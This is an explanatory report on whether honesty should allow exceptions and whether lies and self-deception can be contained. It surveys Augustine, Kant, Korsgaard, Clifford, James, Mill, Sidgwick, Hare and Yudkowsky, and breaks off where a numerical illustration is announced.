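# Whether honesty should allow exceptions, and whether people can keep the exceptions contained

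## What is the question, and what would it mean to contain an exception?

Honesty covers what people tell one another and, in a wider sense, what they allow themselves to believe. Nearly everyone accepts it as a general rule, but people disagree about whether anyone should ever depart from the truth to do some good, and whether a person who does so once, for one purpose, can keep the rest of their speech and thought unaffected. Moral philosophers, psychologists and writers on rationality have worked on parts of this problem.

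People can depart from the truth in what they think as well as in what they say. A guest might eat a bad dinner and tell the host it was good. A student getting tired while reading a textbook might think "my willpower never runs out" and keep reading, knowing that it does run out.

The student is based on a real case. In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), an essay for LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning well, Soares describes entering a mental "compartment", often when studying, in which willpower does not deplete. Soares has since disclaimed the essay, adding that a person can get the same benefits without compromising what they believe.

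### The guest: lies and deception

In this report, a lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, made so that the hearer will take it as the speaker's sincere view. Philosophers dispute the exact wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, which has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The two definitions give different answers in unusual cases. Suppose a crime boss tells a henchman, whom he secretly knows to be an informer, that there are no informers in the organisation. The boss does not expect the henchman to believe this, only to believe that the boss believes it. He has lied under the definition used here, but not under the traditional one.

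Neither version requires the statement to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by making up a location for his comrade, who turns out to be hiding there. The prisoner lied, even though his statement was true. Ordinary speakers seem to use the word "lie" in much the same way. The linguists Coleman and Kay (1981) compared people's reactions to pairs of short stories. According to a passage quoted on hellog (2016), a blog on the history of English, they found that whether people called something a lie depended most on whether the speaker believed it was false, then on whether the speaker intended to deceive, and least on whether it was actually false.

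Whether the guest has lied therefore depends on what the guest wants the host to believe. If both of them treat "that was delicious" as just what people say on leaving, the remark resembles a servant's "Madam is not at home", which caller and servant both understand to mean that Madam does not want visitors. Coleman and Kay held that such remarks are not really lies. But if the guest wants the host to think the food was good, which is the case of interest here, the remark is a white lie, and a white lie is a lie. It is also a prosocial lie, one told to help or spare the person who hears it.

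Deception is wider than lying, since it means intentionally causing a false belief, whether by a lie, a misleading truth or silence. In one of Coleman and Kay's stories, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers truthfully that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with the ex the night before. Her answer is misleading but not a lie. Deception also has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie.

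*Lying and Deception* (Fallis, 2010) reports that some philosophers deny that a liar must intend to deceive. Their examples include a student who tells the dean "I didn't cheat", knowing that the dean knows otherwise, because the dean punishes only those who confess. This dispute doesn't affect the guest's case, since the guest does mean to deceive.

### Jokes, novels and actors

Novelists write hundreds of pages of statements they believe are false, and hardly anyone calls this lying. Marsili (2024), in *Fictions that don't tell the truth*, sets out two rival explanations, using a Jorge Luis Borges story whose narrator claims to have been both a proconsul and a slave in Babylon. One explanation is that Borges is not trying to make readers believe this claim. The other is that he never asserts it, meaning he does not put it forward as true.

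The two explanations usually give the same answer, but they differ on plot twists. Chuck Palahniuk's *Fight Club* leads readers to think that the narrator met a man called Tyler on a beach, when Tyler and the narrator are the same person. Palahniuk intends readers to believe this, yet it would be strange to call him a liar. Marsili concludes that authors can use fiction to mislead, even about the real world, but not to lie. Not everyone accepts this. On the traditional definition, a con artist lies if he jokes about being a billionaire in the hope that his mark will think the joke is a cover for the truth.

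Jokes and plays matter here because they are untruths that the audience can recognize. Gross's *Notes on Honesty*, a survey of the virtue for LessWrong readers, describes phrases such as "once upon a time" as envelopes that stop people from taking the contents literally. Trouble starts when the untruth is harder to recognize, as when an actor in a lab coat praises a drug in an advertisement. The host can't tell that the guest's compliment is untrue, and the compliment would fail if the host could. The guest therefore has to contain the exception alone, whereas a theatre audience helps to keep a play separate from life.

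### The student: self-deception and the two kinds of truthfulness

The student has not strictly lied, because the traditional definition of lying requires a second person. The nearest concept is self-deception, which means forming or keeping a belief because one wants it, against the evidence one has. *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) gives the example of a businesswoman who sees signs that her firm will fail, insists that things are picking up, and takes out a loan on that basis.

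If self-deception worked like deceiving someone else, it would seem impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes. A deceiver knows the truth while the deceived person believes the opposite, so a self-deceiver would have to believe both at once. A trick also seems bound to fail on someone who knows it is a trick. Some philosophers answer by dividing the mind, or by spreading the process over enough time for the person to forget how it began. Alfred Mele drops the comparison with deceiving someone else. On Mele's account, people deceive themselves, roughly, if they acquire a false belief because desire biased how they handled the evidence, while the evidence they hold favours the opposite. A mother who wants her daughter to have no learning difficulties can misread school reports in this way without planning to fool herself.

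The student is a harder case than the mother because the student does plan it. They choose the sentence about willpower because it is useful, knowing that it is false, as in the second paradox. Soares avoids this problem by denying that full belief is needed and claiming only a "local belief", which means acting as if the sentence were true. That may be closer to what philosophers call acceptance, treating a claim as true for a given purpose without necessarily believing it. So the student is self-deceived only if they come to believe the sentence.

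Truthfulness in speech and truthfulness in thought can fail separately. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the philosopher Bernard Williams calls these virtues Sincerity and Accuracy. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sincerity is expressing what one in fact believes, and Accuracy is weighing the evidence carefully before accepting a belief. Colin McGinn, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in 2003, gave the example of a cigarette executive. An executive who sincerely thinks cigarettes harmless after wishfully ignoring the best evidence fails in Accuracy, while one who knows the evidence and lies about it fails in Sincerity.

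Everyday language doesn't clearly separate dishonesty from sloppy thinking. Gross admits to considering an acquaintance nearly as dishonest as she is foolish because she passes on badly founded claims, even though she believes them. Gross also cites the blogger Scott Alexander's warning that if "lie" comes to cover sloppy thinking, people lose the word they need for deliberate deceit.

A parallel distinction, between epistemic and instrumental rationality, concerns what a departure from truth is good or bad for. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence, and instrumental rationality is choosing what best achieves one's goals. Yudkowsky's *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009) compares epistemic rationality to drawing an accurate map, and gives the example of someone whose mental map shows a bookcase where there is none, who walks over for a book and is disappointed.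 The goals in instrumental rationality need not be selfish, so a guest's wish for the host to go to bed happy counts.

Both the guest and the student sacrifice truth for some other goal, but they differ in who ends up with the false belief. The guest still knows that the dinner was bad, while the host now believes it was good. The student is the one who takes on the false belief, and also the one who gets the extra hours of study, if the trick works at all.

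### Would it be right, and would it stay put?

Suppose the guest's remark has no consequence except that the host has a pleasant evening. The guest remembers exactly how the food tasted and remains as truthful about everything else as before. We can then ask whether the remark was right, which is a question about *rightness*. Whether things would really go this way is a separate question, about *containment*. Containment means keeping a local exception, one meant for a single context or purpose, from affecting beliefs, habits or judgements outside it.

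People who reject the white lie may do so on either ground. Williams held that a liar betrays the hearer's trust and exerts power over the hearer by manipulating what they believe. Someone who objects only for these reasons will object to the guest's remark even if the evening goes well, and no experiment on how lies spread will change their mind. Someone else may see nothing wrong with a perfectly isolated white lie but doubt that any exist, and that objection depends almost entirely on what the experiments show.

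Whether an exception to honesty is right doesn't depend only on whether people can contain it. Gross describes a circle of friends who always tell one another "you look beautiful in that". Even if they flatter one another only about clothes, they can't learn from one another whether anything suits them, and a frank answer starts to seem unfriendly. An exception can also be justified even if it makes other lies more likely. A person who lies to the Gestapo about where a family is hiding may become a little readier to lie afterwards, but most people would still think the lie justified.

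How should someone act if they expect to fail at containing their exceptions? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a closely related problem. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a certain book, and can do so only by accepting the commission, but would very probably never write the review after accepting. Jackson and Pargetter, who devised the case in 1986, held that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that nobody can do both, so such a view gives Procrastinate duties that cannot all be met. One can avoid this by holding that Procrastinate ought to accept despite these bad habits.

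The guest could be in Procrastinate's position. Lying once and leaving it there may be the guest's best option, but if the guest will not leave it there, lying once may be worse than telling an awkward truth. Someone on Kiesewetter's side could reply that the guest should simply leave it there. This reply has some force when the failure would be a choice, such as telling another lie next week. It has less force when the failure is not up to the person. The student, for example, cannot just decide that a sentence they have rehearsed all term will leave no trace.

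One possible means of containment is compartmentalisation, which means keeping beliefs or ways of reasoning separate so that they do not correct or influence one another. LessWrong's *Compartmentalization* gives the example of a religious scientist who does not apply scientific thinking outside the lab. Such separation is often unintended. Salamon's *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010) points out that no mind with limited processing can revise every relevant belief after each new piece of evidence, so some beliefs stay separate by accident. The existence of compartments is therefore weak evidence that a person can create one deliberately and maintain it. Soares advised checking the compartmentalised beliefs regularly against one's real ones and taking great care that they do not leak.

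### Three ways an exception can spread

When containment fails, the result is a spillover. Spillovers differ in what spreads, which can be the content of the falsehood, the habit of departing from the truth, or the judgement about when departing from it is allowed. This classification is the report's own, though writers on honesty describe examples that fit it.

**Content** escapes when the falsehood enters reasoning it was not meant for. The student, planning the week before exams, schedules fourteen-hour days with no rest because they assume that willpower never runs out. An observer could detect this by comparing the student's decisions outside the study session with those of similar students who never rehearsed the sentence. If the rehearsers plan longer days or bet more on their own stamina, content has escaped, whereas matching plans would be evidence of containment. Asking the student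 whether they really believe the sentence is a poorer test, since a person can disown a sentence and still plan by it.

Exceptions can spread through **habit**, when one departure from honesty makes the next easier, whatever the next one is about. Gross's example is the fish story, in which an angler exaggerates a catch and everybody expects it. Telling such stories can build a habit of embellishment that carries over to places where listeners want the facts. Evidence for this would be that people lie more often, or with less hesitation, after telling a lie than they would have if they hadn't told it. A steady or falling rate would be evidence against it. Finding that people who lie at dinner also lie at work would show very little, because some people may be readier to lie everywhere. A good test therefore has to change whether people tell the first lie, for instance by random assignment,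 and then observe what they do next.

**Judgement.** Here the person stretches the exception in their own favour. The guest has a rule to lie only to spare someone's feelings. A month later the guest dents a car borrowed from a friend and says nothing, reasoning that the news would only upset the friend. The rule's wording has not changed, but the rule now protects the guest. This is a form of motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants shapes how they reason. Gross suspects that adults do something similar with children, approving of a few untruths for good reasons and then extending that approval to untruths without good reasons.

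A researcher could test for a spillover of judgement by keeping the facts of a case the same and changing only who gains from the lie. The exception is contained if people's verdicts stay the same whoever gains, but it is stretching if they find the lie justified more often when they gain themselves. Asking people whether they have stretched the rule is of little use, because those who have will usually believe they are still following it.

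## Why have some philosophers allowed no exceptions at all?

Augustine and Immanuel Kant defended a rule of truthfulness in speech that allows no exceptions, whatever the apparent benefit. The Victorian mathematician William Clifford defended an equally strict rule for belief. Some of their arguments depend on exceptions spreading, but others would hold even if people could contain every exception.

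### Augustine's eight kinds of lie

The Christian theologian Augustine wrote *On Lying* in about 395 and returned to the subject many years later in *To Consentius, Against Lying*. He describes the liar as having a double heart, thinking one thing and saying another, so an honest mistake is not a lie.

Augustine found it harder to decide whether a liar must want to deceive. Suppose a man knows that robbers are waiting on a road and wants to keep a friend off it. The friend distrusts him and will believe the opposite of whatever he says, so he says that the road is clear. He has said something false so that his friend will believe the truth. *On Lying* leaves this case open and deals with what everyone agrees is a lie, a falsehood told in order to deceive. Augustine ranks such lies in eight kinds, from the gravest to the mildest:

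1. lies in religious teaching
2. lies that hurt someone and help nobody
3. lies that help one person by hurting another
4. lies told for the pleasure of lying
5. lies told to please people in conversation
6. lies that hurt nobody and help someone, such as hiding the whereabouts of a person's money from a thief
7. lies that hurt nobody and may save a life
8. lies that hurt nobody and protect someone from sexual violation

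The guest's compliment to the host seems to belong to the fifth of Augustine's eight kinds of lie, which would make it worse than a lie that saves a life. But Augustine held that all eight are sins.

His main argument is theological. He reads the Bible as saying that a lie kills the liar's soul, whereas a murderer kills only the body. Eternal life is worth more than bodily life, and the command to love one's neighbour as oneself can't require someone to give up eternal life so that another person can live a little longer. So nobody should lie, even to save a life. Anyone who accepts these premises must also reject a perfectly contained lie, because the act of lying itself damages the soul. Someone who doesn't believe that liars lose eternal life can ignore the argument.

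Augustine has another argument that relies less on theology. In *Against Lying*, he argues that if a good purpose can excuse a lie, it can also excuse forging a will so that the money goes to someone who will feed the hungry. And if we may do wrong to prevent a worse wrong, anyone can make us do wrong by threatening something worse. He concludes that some acts are wrong whatever their purpose, and that people answer only for their own sins. This argument applies even if people can keep the exceptions perfectly contained. But he assumes that lying, like theft and adultery, is one of the acts that no purpose can excuse. Augustine himself says that other acts, such as giving food to the poor, are good or bad depending on the motive, and a defender of white lies will say the same of lying.

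The rest of Augustine's case depends on the consequences of lying. His correspondent Consentius wanted Catholics to pose as Priscillianists, members of a secretive sect, to expose them. Augustine objected that the converts would never know whether their new teachers were lying to them again. If people know that good men lie when it seems useful, they cannot fully rely on any good man's word. This argument depends on hearers losing trust, so it has no force against a lie that nobody ever suspects.

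Augustine also considers a gravely ill man who asks whether his only son is alive. The son has died, and the news would kill the father, but silence would give the answer away. Augustine admits that the case moves him greatly, but argues that if we allow this lie, lying will grow "little by little" until nothing can stop it. He complains that learned men were already drawing up rules for when to commit perjury. *On Lying* adds that people who permit a small evil to avoid a greater one tend to treat whatever they most dread as the greater evil. These are early descriptions of spillovers of habit and judgement. Augustine supports them with scripture and observation, and both spillovers could occur in some people and not in others.

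Augustine's strict rule forbids lying even to save a life, but it leaves room for silence and even for some truths that mislead. He praises Firmus, a bishop who told the emperor's officers that he would neither lie nor betray the man he was hiding. Firmus held out under torture, and the emperor, impressed, pardoned the man. If the officers ask about a particular house, refusing to answer would suggest that the man is there, so Augustine advises saying that you know where he is but will never show them. Augustine also defends Abraham for calling his wife Sarah his sister, because she was in fact his half-sister.

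### Kant, Constant and the murderer

*Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (Timmermann, 2025) reports that by the late eighteenth century, philosophers discussed lying to murderers much as they now discuss runaway trolleys. The French writer Benjamin Constant claimed that a "German philosopher" thought it a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether the friend he was chasing was hiding in our house. Kant had not defended such an absolute duty in print, and in lectures in the 1770s he had allowed untruths in extreme cases. But he accepted that Constant's charge applied to him and defended the view in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). He assumed that the householder has to answer yes or no, and so cannot give Firmus's reply.

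Constant objected that every duty corresponds to someone's right, so we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. He argued that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others, which means the murderer has no right to an honest answer.

Kant replied that a "right to the truth" makes no sense, since nobody's will can settle whether a statement is true. He also denied that the duty depends on who is asking. His own argument has four steps:

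1. A liar does as much as one person can to make people stop believing declarations in general.
2. Contracts depend on people believing declarations, so rights based on contracts would lose their force.
3. That is a wrong to humanity, even if the lie wrongs nobody in particular.
4. Truthfulness is therefore a duty in every statement one cannot avoid making.

Whether Kant's argument still applies to a perfectly contained lie depends on how he thinks lying undermines contracts. If he means that each lie actually reduces trust, a lie that only the murderer hears does next to nothing to contracts. If he means that a right to lie is incompatible in principle with a system of contracts, it doesn't matter whether anyone finds out. Kant's text favours the second reading, because he says that the liar does wrong "formally, though not materially".

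On that reading, Kant still has to explain why an exception for murderers would undermine contracts. Courts already make such exceptions. Timmermann, in the *Introduction* to a 2025 book on Kant's essay, quotes Adam Smith's view that it would be ridiculous for a judge to enforce a promise that a highwayman had extracted from a traveller by threatening to kill him. Refusing to enforce that promise doesn't make ordinary contracts less certain. Timmermann calls Kant's contract argument "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis.

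Kant also argued that the liar must answer for whatever follows. Suppose the householder lies to the murderer that the friend is out, but the friend has slipped out unnoticed. If the murderer meets the friend outside and kills him, the householder is to blame, on Kant's view. A truthful householder harms the friend only by accident, because duty left no choice about what to say. This last point assumes that the duty has no exceptions, so it cannot help to prove that the duty has none.

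### Lying as a wrong to the liar

Kant gave a different argument in the "Doctrine of Virtue", the part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that deals with ethics rather than law. There he treated truthfulness as a duty to oneself. He held that speech exists to communicate thoughts, so someone who says what they do not think uses their power of speech against its purpose. In his view, liars treat themselves as mere instruments for producing words, and so throw away their dignity as human beings.

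This argument does not depend on harm to others. Timmermann quotes Kant's remark that a proof based on the harm lies do would establish a duty of benevolence rather than a duty of truthfulness. The argument therefore applies even to a lie that stays completely contained. Its weak point is the idea that speech has a natural purpose which people must respect. Zanchet, in *Towards a Holistic View of Self-Deception in Kant's Moral Psychology*, denies that Kant's ban rests on such a principle, and thinks Kant's comparison between lying to others and deceiving oneself is useful for understanding self-deception.

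That comparison returns to the question of whether exceptions can be contained. Kant describes a man who tells himself that he believes in a divine judge, although he finds no such belief in himself, because professing it can do no harm and might be useful. The student does something similar with the sentence about willpower. Kant condemns the man for the inner lie itself, but adds that untruthfulness spreads from there into his dealings with other people. Kant's main argument doesn't depend on this added psychological claim.

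Kant was less certain about politeness. Signing a letter "your obedient servant" seems harmless because it deceives nobody. But an author might ask a reader, "How do you like my work?" The reader could dodge the question with a joke, but few people can think of one in time, and the author will take any hesitation as an insult. He asks whether the reader may say what the author expects to hear, and leaves the question unanswered.

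### What Kant's principles forbid, according to Korsgaard

Kant's conclusion about the murderer may not follow from his own theory. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) tests the case against two versions of the categorical imperative, Kant's basic moral principle, and gets a different answer from each.

Under the Formula of Universal Law, people should act only on policies they could will everyone to follow. Korsgaard takes this to mean that a policy is wrong if it would stop working once everyone adopted it. If everyone who needed money made false promises to repay, nobody would lend. Most lies fail this test because they work only if people usually tell the truth in such situations.

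The lie to the murderer passes the test because it would still work if everyone lied to murderers. A murderer who hopes to learn something by asking has to hide his purpose, so he assumes the householder doesn't know he is a murderer and expects an honest answer. This reasoning no longer applies if he announces his purpose. Korsgaard thinks the householder should then refuse to answer, and may lie in self-defence only if the murderer uses force to get an answer.

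Timmermann doubts that permission to lie should depend on the murderer's dishonesty, and points out that in the traditional story the murderer arrives openly, weapon in hand. Alexander Pruss's *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the Formula of Universal Law forbids the lie after all. Korsgaard herself notes an awkward result. If a philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey in order to find deserving people to give money to, someone who sees through the pretence could lie to get the money, and that lie would pass the same test.

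Kant's Formula of Humanity forbids treating people merely as means. Korsgaard's test for this is whether the other person could possibly assent to what one is doing. Nobody can assent to a lie, because a lie works only on someone who doesn't know about it. If a lender sees through a borrower's false promise to repay a loan but hands over the money anyway, the lender is making a gift rather than accepting the promise. So every lie fails the test, including one told to a murderer to protect the intended victim. Korsgaard thinks Kant's strictness comes from this ideal of dealing openly with other people.

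This is a better argument against the guest than the one about contracts, and it doesn't depend on the exception spreading. The guest decides what the host will believe and gives the host no say in it. Korsgaard holds that this matters even if the host would gladly have agreed to a kind word about the food, because what counts is whether people get to choose, whatever they would have chosen. She also considers a patient who tells a doctor to hide a fatal illness even if the patient later asks about it. If the patient does ask, they can't be sure the answer is true.

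Korsgaard proposes a theory with two levels, under which the householder may lie to the murderer. The Formula of Humanity governs ordinary life, but where following it would make someone a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and only the Formula of Universal Law still applies without exception. The householder then has good reason to lie, both to help the friend and to avoid letting the murderer exploit their honesty. Korsgaard prefers this theory to a rule that permits lying when the consequences of honesty would be "very bad", because people would soon ask why slightly bad consequences aren't enough. Seana Shiffrin later argued instead that a false answer to the murderer need not count as a lie.

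### Clifford's shipowner

Clifford applied a strict rule to belief. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) he describes a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner is unsure whether she is seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that she has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence, and stops suspecting the builders. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks, and he collects the insurance.

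Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths, because he had no right to believe the ship was sound on the evidence he had. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship arrives safely, and finds the owner just as guilty. He agrees that the owner had a duty to inspect the ship whatever he believed, but argues that the belief was wrong too, and not only sending the ship, because a person who already holds a belief, or wants to, can't investigate it fairly.

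So far this covers only beliefs on which something depends, but Clifford concludes that it is wrong for anyone, anywhere, to believe anything on insufficient evidence. To reach that conclusion he needs a claim about habit. He argues that each unsupported belief, however trivial, makes a person readier to accept others like it and less able to doubt and weigh evidence. He compares this to theft, which may do no harm if the owner never misses the money but still makes the thief dishonest. In the same way, a belief may be true, or never affect what anyone does, but holding it without evidence makes the believer credulous. Credulity also harms other people, because those around a credulous person find that person easy to lie to and get into the habit of lying.

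Clifford's case against trivial beliefs therefore depends largely on the claim that believing one thing without enough evidence makes a person more credulous about others. If the student could rehearse the sentence about willpower without this effect, Clifford would have a much weaker objection to it. The shipowner would still be guilty, because he risked other people's lives. Clifford doesn't measure the effect, and even if he is right that small beliefs make people more credulous, the harm from one of them might be too slight to matter.

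### James's reply

According to Bivona, in *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*, Clifford's paper caused a controversy and helped to prompt a response from William James twenty years later. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), James, an American philosopher and psychologist, argued that people may sometimes let their hopes decide what they believe. They may do so only when the evidence cannot settle the question and the choice is of a kind that James called a genuine option. Such a choice has to meet three conditions:

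- **Live.** Both possibilities must appeal to the person as something they could really believe. James told his audience that a choice between theosophy and Islam would probably be dead for them, while one between Christianity and agnosticism would be live.
- **Forced.** There must be no way to avoid choosing. Someone told to go out either with an umbrella or without one can stay at home.
- **Momentous.** The opportunity must be rare, the stakes high or the decision hard to reverse, as with an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.

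James thought Clifford had confused two aims, gaining truths and avoiding errors. A person who believes nothing without sufficient evidence will avoid many errors but miss some truths. How to balance the two aims is partly a matter of temperament, and James thought Clifford was choosing out of fear of error. James agreed that people should wait for the evidence when there is no hurry, as in most scientific work.

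His most forceful examples are beliefs that help to make themselves true. A few bandits can rob a whole train because each passenger expects to be shot if they resist alone. If every passenger believed that the others would rise too, they would all rise, and nobody would attempt the robbery. Friendship can work similarly, since a person who waits for proof of being liked before showing warmth may never be liked. In such cases the evidence arrives only after someone has believed without it, so Clifford's rule would stop people from reaching the truth.

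Clifford has a possible answer, because *The Ethics of Belief* permits acting on probabilities when the evidence does not yet justify belief. A passenger could stand up in the hope that others will follow, without being convinced that they will. This is acceptance rather than belief. James would not have been satisfied, since he measured belief by willingness to act and saw little difference between acceptance and belief. The disagreement depends partly on whether acting as if something were true can have the same effect as believing it. If it can, the train example gives no reason to believe anything without evidence.

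James's permission does not obviously help the student, who has good evidence that willpower runs out. It would help only if believing the sentence made it true, or true enough to matter. The permission is also hard to contain, because the person who wants the belief also decides whether the evidence is inconclusive. The shipowner does not qualify, since he could have found out whether the ship was sound by having it inspected. But he talked himself into trusting the ship, and he might also have talked himself into thinking that an inspection would settle nothing.

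## Could a rule without exceptions be justified by its results?

Augustine and Kant had arguments against lying that apply even to a lie that does only good. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can't use those arguments. If a lie makes things better overall, they have to say it was right to tell it. Several of them have still advised against weighing each lie as the occasion arises, because they think people who decide case by case will often get worse results than people who keep to a rule.

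### Mill and the convenient lie

John Stuart Mill was a utilitarian, a consequentialist who measures results by happiness. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he answers critics who accuse utilitarians of putting expediency before principle. His example is a lie that gets someone out of a momentary embarrassment. Mill argues that such a lie, though it looks useful, does two kinds of harm that the liar may overlook. It weakens the liar's sensitivity about telling the truth, which Mill considers one of the most useful feelings a person can have. It also makes people less able to rely on one another's word, and Mill thinks nothing holds back civilisation more than a lack of such trust.

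Mill still allows exceptions. A person may deny a fact to a criminal, or keep bad news from someone who is dangerously ill, when a denial is the only way to save somebody from a great and undeserved harm. So he could have allowed the lie in Augustine's example of a sick father whose son has died. But Mill wants people to acknowledge each exception and, if possible, define its limits, so that it does not "extend itself beyond the need".

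Mill also does not expect anyone to work out the effects of lying on the spot. People can rely on what mankind has learned about lying, just as sailors rely on the astronomical tables in a nautical almanac instead of calculating their own.

Mill's critics also said that a utilitarian under temptation would make an exception of his own case. Mill replied that every moral code leaves some room for circumstances, and that this room allows self-deception and dishonest reasoning. This is a fair answer to critics whose own codes are flexible, but a weaker one to someone who wants a code that leaves no such room. Even Augustine's rule left some room, though, because it permitted some true but misleading statements.

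### Sidgwick on exceptions and secrecy

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), observed that most people would lie to an invalid to prevent a dangerous shock. He thought that once we allow any well-meant deception, we can decide how far to go only by weighing the benefit of each deception against the damage to mutual confidence.

Some moralists argued against allowing any such lies. If everyone knew that lying was permissible in certain circumstances, they said, nobody would believe what people said in those circumstances, and the lies would be useless. Sidgwick replied that this might be a good thing, because people who ask questions they have no right to ask would learn nothing. He also doubted that knowing a lie was permissible would always stop people from believing it. Jurors know that a barrister has to argue for the client, but a skilful barrister can still convince them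 that he thinks the client is innocent.

Sidgwick held that an exception made for general reasons is really a more complicated rule. Suppose a man lies about how he voted in a secret ballot. Misleading the questioner is desirable, and if people stop believing what voters say about their votes, the ballot becomes more secret. These reasons apply to every voter, so the man can want everyone to follow a rule that allows this lie.

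The harder case is a liar who would not want others to do the same. Mill had argued that people should abstain from some acts because they belong to a class that would do harm if everyone practised it. But Sidgwick pointed out that an act which is harmful when many people do it may be harmless when one does, just as a single traveller can safely cross a bridge that an army might break. He accepted that a lone liar could sometimes be justified, but thought such cases very rare. He contrasted lying with celibacy, which everyone can approve of without endangering the population, because the desire to marry doesn't depend on thinking marriage a duty. But reluctance to lie does depend on thinking that lying is wrong, so Sidgwick expected it to fade once people generally considered lying legitimate.

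The lone liar therefore needs other people to go on believing in the rule. Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that people should keep this conclusion fairly secret too. Bernard Williams condemned the view as "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to the way colonial officials governed by principles they hid from the people they ruled. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), arguing that consequentialism does seem to imply that secrecy can sometimes make an act right.

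Secrecy is a particularly awkward defence of lying, because the liar must then deceive people about the rule as well as the facts. Meta-honesty, a more recent proposal, would forbid this extra deception. Sidgwick himself warned that concealment usually damages a person's habits of truthfulness. He also observed that when a profession relaxes an ordinary moral rule for its members, it usually does so for their convenience. Both remarks support a stricter rule than his theory requires.

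### Hare's two levels and Williams's doubt

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare tried to explain how a utilitarian could hold firmly to simple rules. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow principles they mostly learned as children, such as "don't lie". At the critical level, they compare consequences to choose which principles to live by and to settle conflicts between them. In one of Hare's examples, a father has promised his children a picnic when an old friend turns up and wants to see the Oxford colleges. The father may decide on reflection to show his friend round, but he will still feel that he ought to have kept his promise.

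Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could do all its moral thinking at the critical level. People lack the time and information for this, and they are tempted to favour themselves. They do better to train themselves in good principles and feel bad about breaking them. On this view, the guest shouldn't calculate at the dinner table, but should ask in a calmer moment whether people do better with a principle that permits kind compliments or one that forbids them.

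Williams doubted that anyone could keep the two levels apart. To resist temptation, people have to value truthfulness for its own sake, but when they think critically, they believe it matters only because of its results. Williams thought a person could not hold both attitudes without somehow forgetting the critical one while acting on the other. *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (1994) discusses a possible reply, that people think in the two ways at different times and so never vividly see the contradiction. It objects that even if this worked, it would be "a sort of mystification".

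The student has to keep a useful falsehood from affecting the rest of their thinking. Hare's utilitarian has the reverse problem of keeping what they regard as the true account of morality from weakening their everyday habits. Williams may have exaggerated the difficulty. Parents can believe that love for children evolved because it helped genes to survive, and love their own children no less. But that belief only explains where their love came from, whereas Hare's utilitarian thinks results justify being truthful and would have to give up the principle if the results changed. That makes the justification harder to ignore when a lie looks useful.

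### Yudkowsky's ethical injunctions

In October 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to found LessWrong, published a series of posts on why people should refuse to do some things that seem right to them. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* he suggests that humans evolved to seek power in the sincere belief that they will use it for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, a person's feeling that cheating their way to power would be best for everyone is poor evidence that it would be, so people should refuse to cheat for power even when it seems to benefit the group. Yudkowsky considers this a form of consequentialism, applied to ways of thinking instead of single acts. He wouldn't impose the rule on a mind without the bias, such as a well-designed AI.

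Six days later, in "Ethical Injunctions", he extended the argument to self-deception. Some false beliefs have surely left people better off, just as some lottery tickets win, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will. He also compares self-deception to a bet that usually wins a little and occasionally ruins the person who makes it. His example is someone who has taken comfort in religious faith for years, then finds a lump and prays instead of going to a doctor. Yudkowsky thinks such bets are worse than lies because self-deceivers no longer know the truth and so can't estimate how much harm their mistake might do. The student has some protection, as long as they remember that willpower runs out.

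Yudkowsky was less sure that any such rule should be absolute. He describes the wartime saboteur Knut Haukelid, who boarded a Norwegian ferry that was carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. When the watchman found him and his companions, Haukelid said they were escaping from the Gestapo, and the watchman let them stay. Haukelid thought of warning him but decided it would endanger the mission. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky writes that he can't say a word against what Haukelid did, although he thinks Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway.

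Yudkowsky's post "Protected From Myself" gives a more personal reason for honesty. People had urged him to exaggerate how soon superhuman AI would arrive to win support for his work. He later discovered that he had made fundamental mistakes and had to change his plans. Because he had told his supporters what he really thought, he could just list his reasons for changing his mind. If he had lied to them, he would have had to explain away the lies as well. He argues that no calculation beforehand could have included this benefit, because he didn't know he was wrong. He admits he may be imagining how much his ethics helped him. His story is also one person's account, and nobody knows how he would have fared if he had lied.

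A rule can also create the opportunity that tempts people to break it. LessWrong's *ethical injunction* gives the example of someone planning a murder who confesses to a priest only because priests don't testify. If priests made an exception for murderers, murderers would stop confessing and priests would have nothing to report. Likewise, people ask a frank friend about their work because they expect a frank answer. If the friend tells a kind lie instead, the lie exploits trust that a reputation for honesty created. But if the lie stays secret, the reputation survives, so the argument is weaker against a single hidden lie than against a known policy of lying.

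### A numerical illustration

The following model uses invented numbers to show what determines how bad someone's judgement has to be before they should stop making exceptions.

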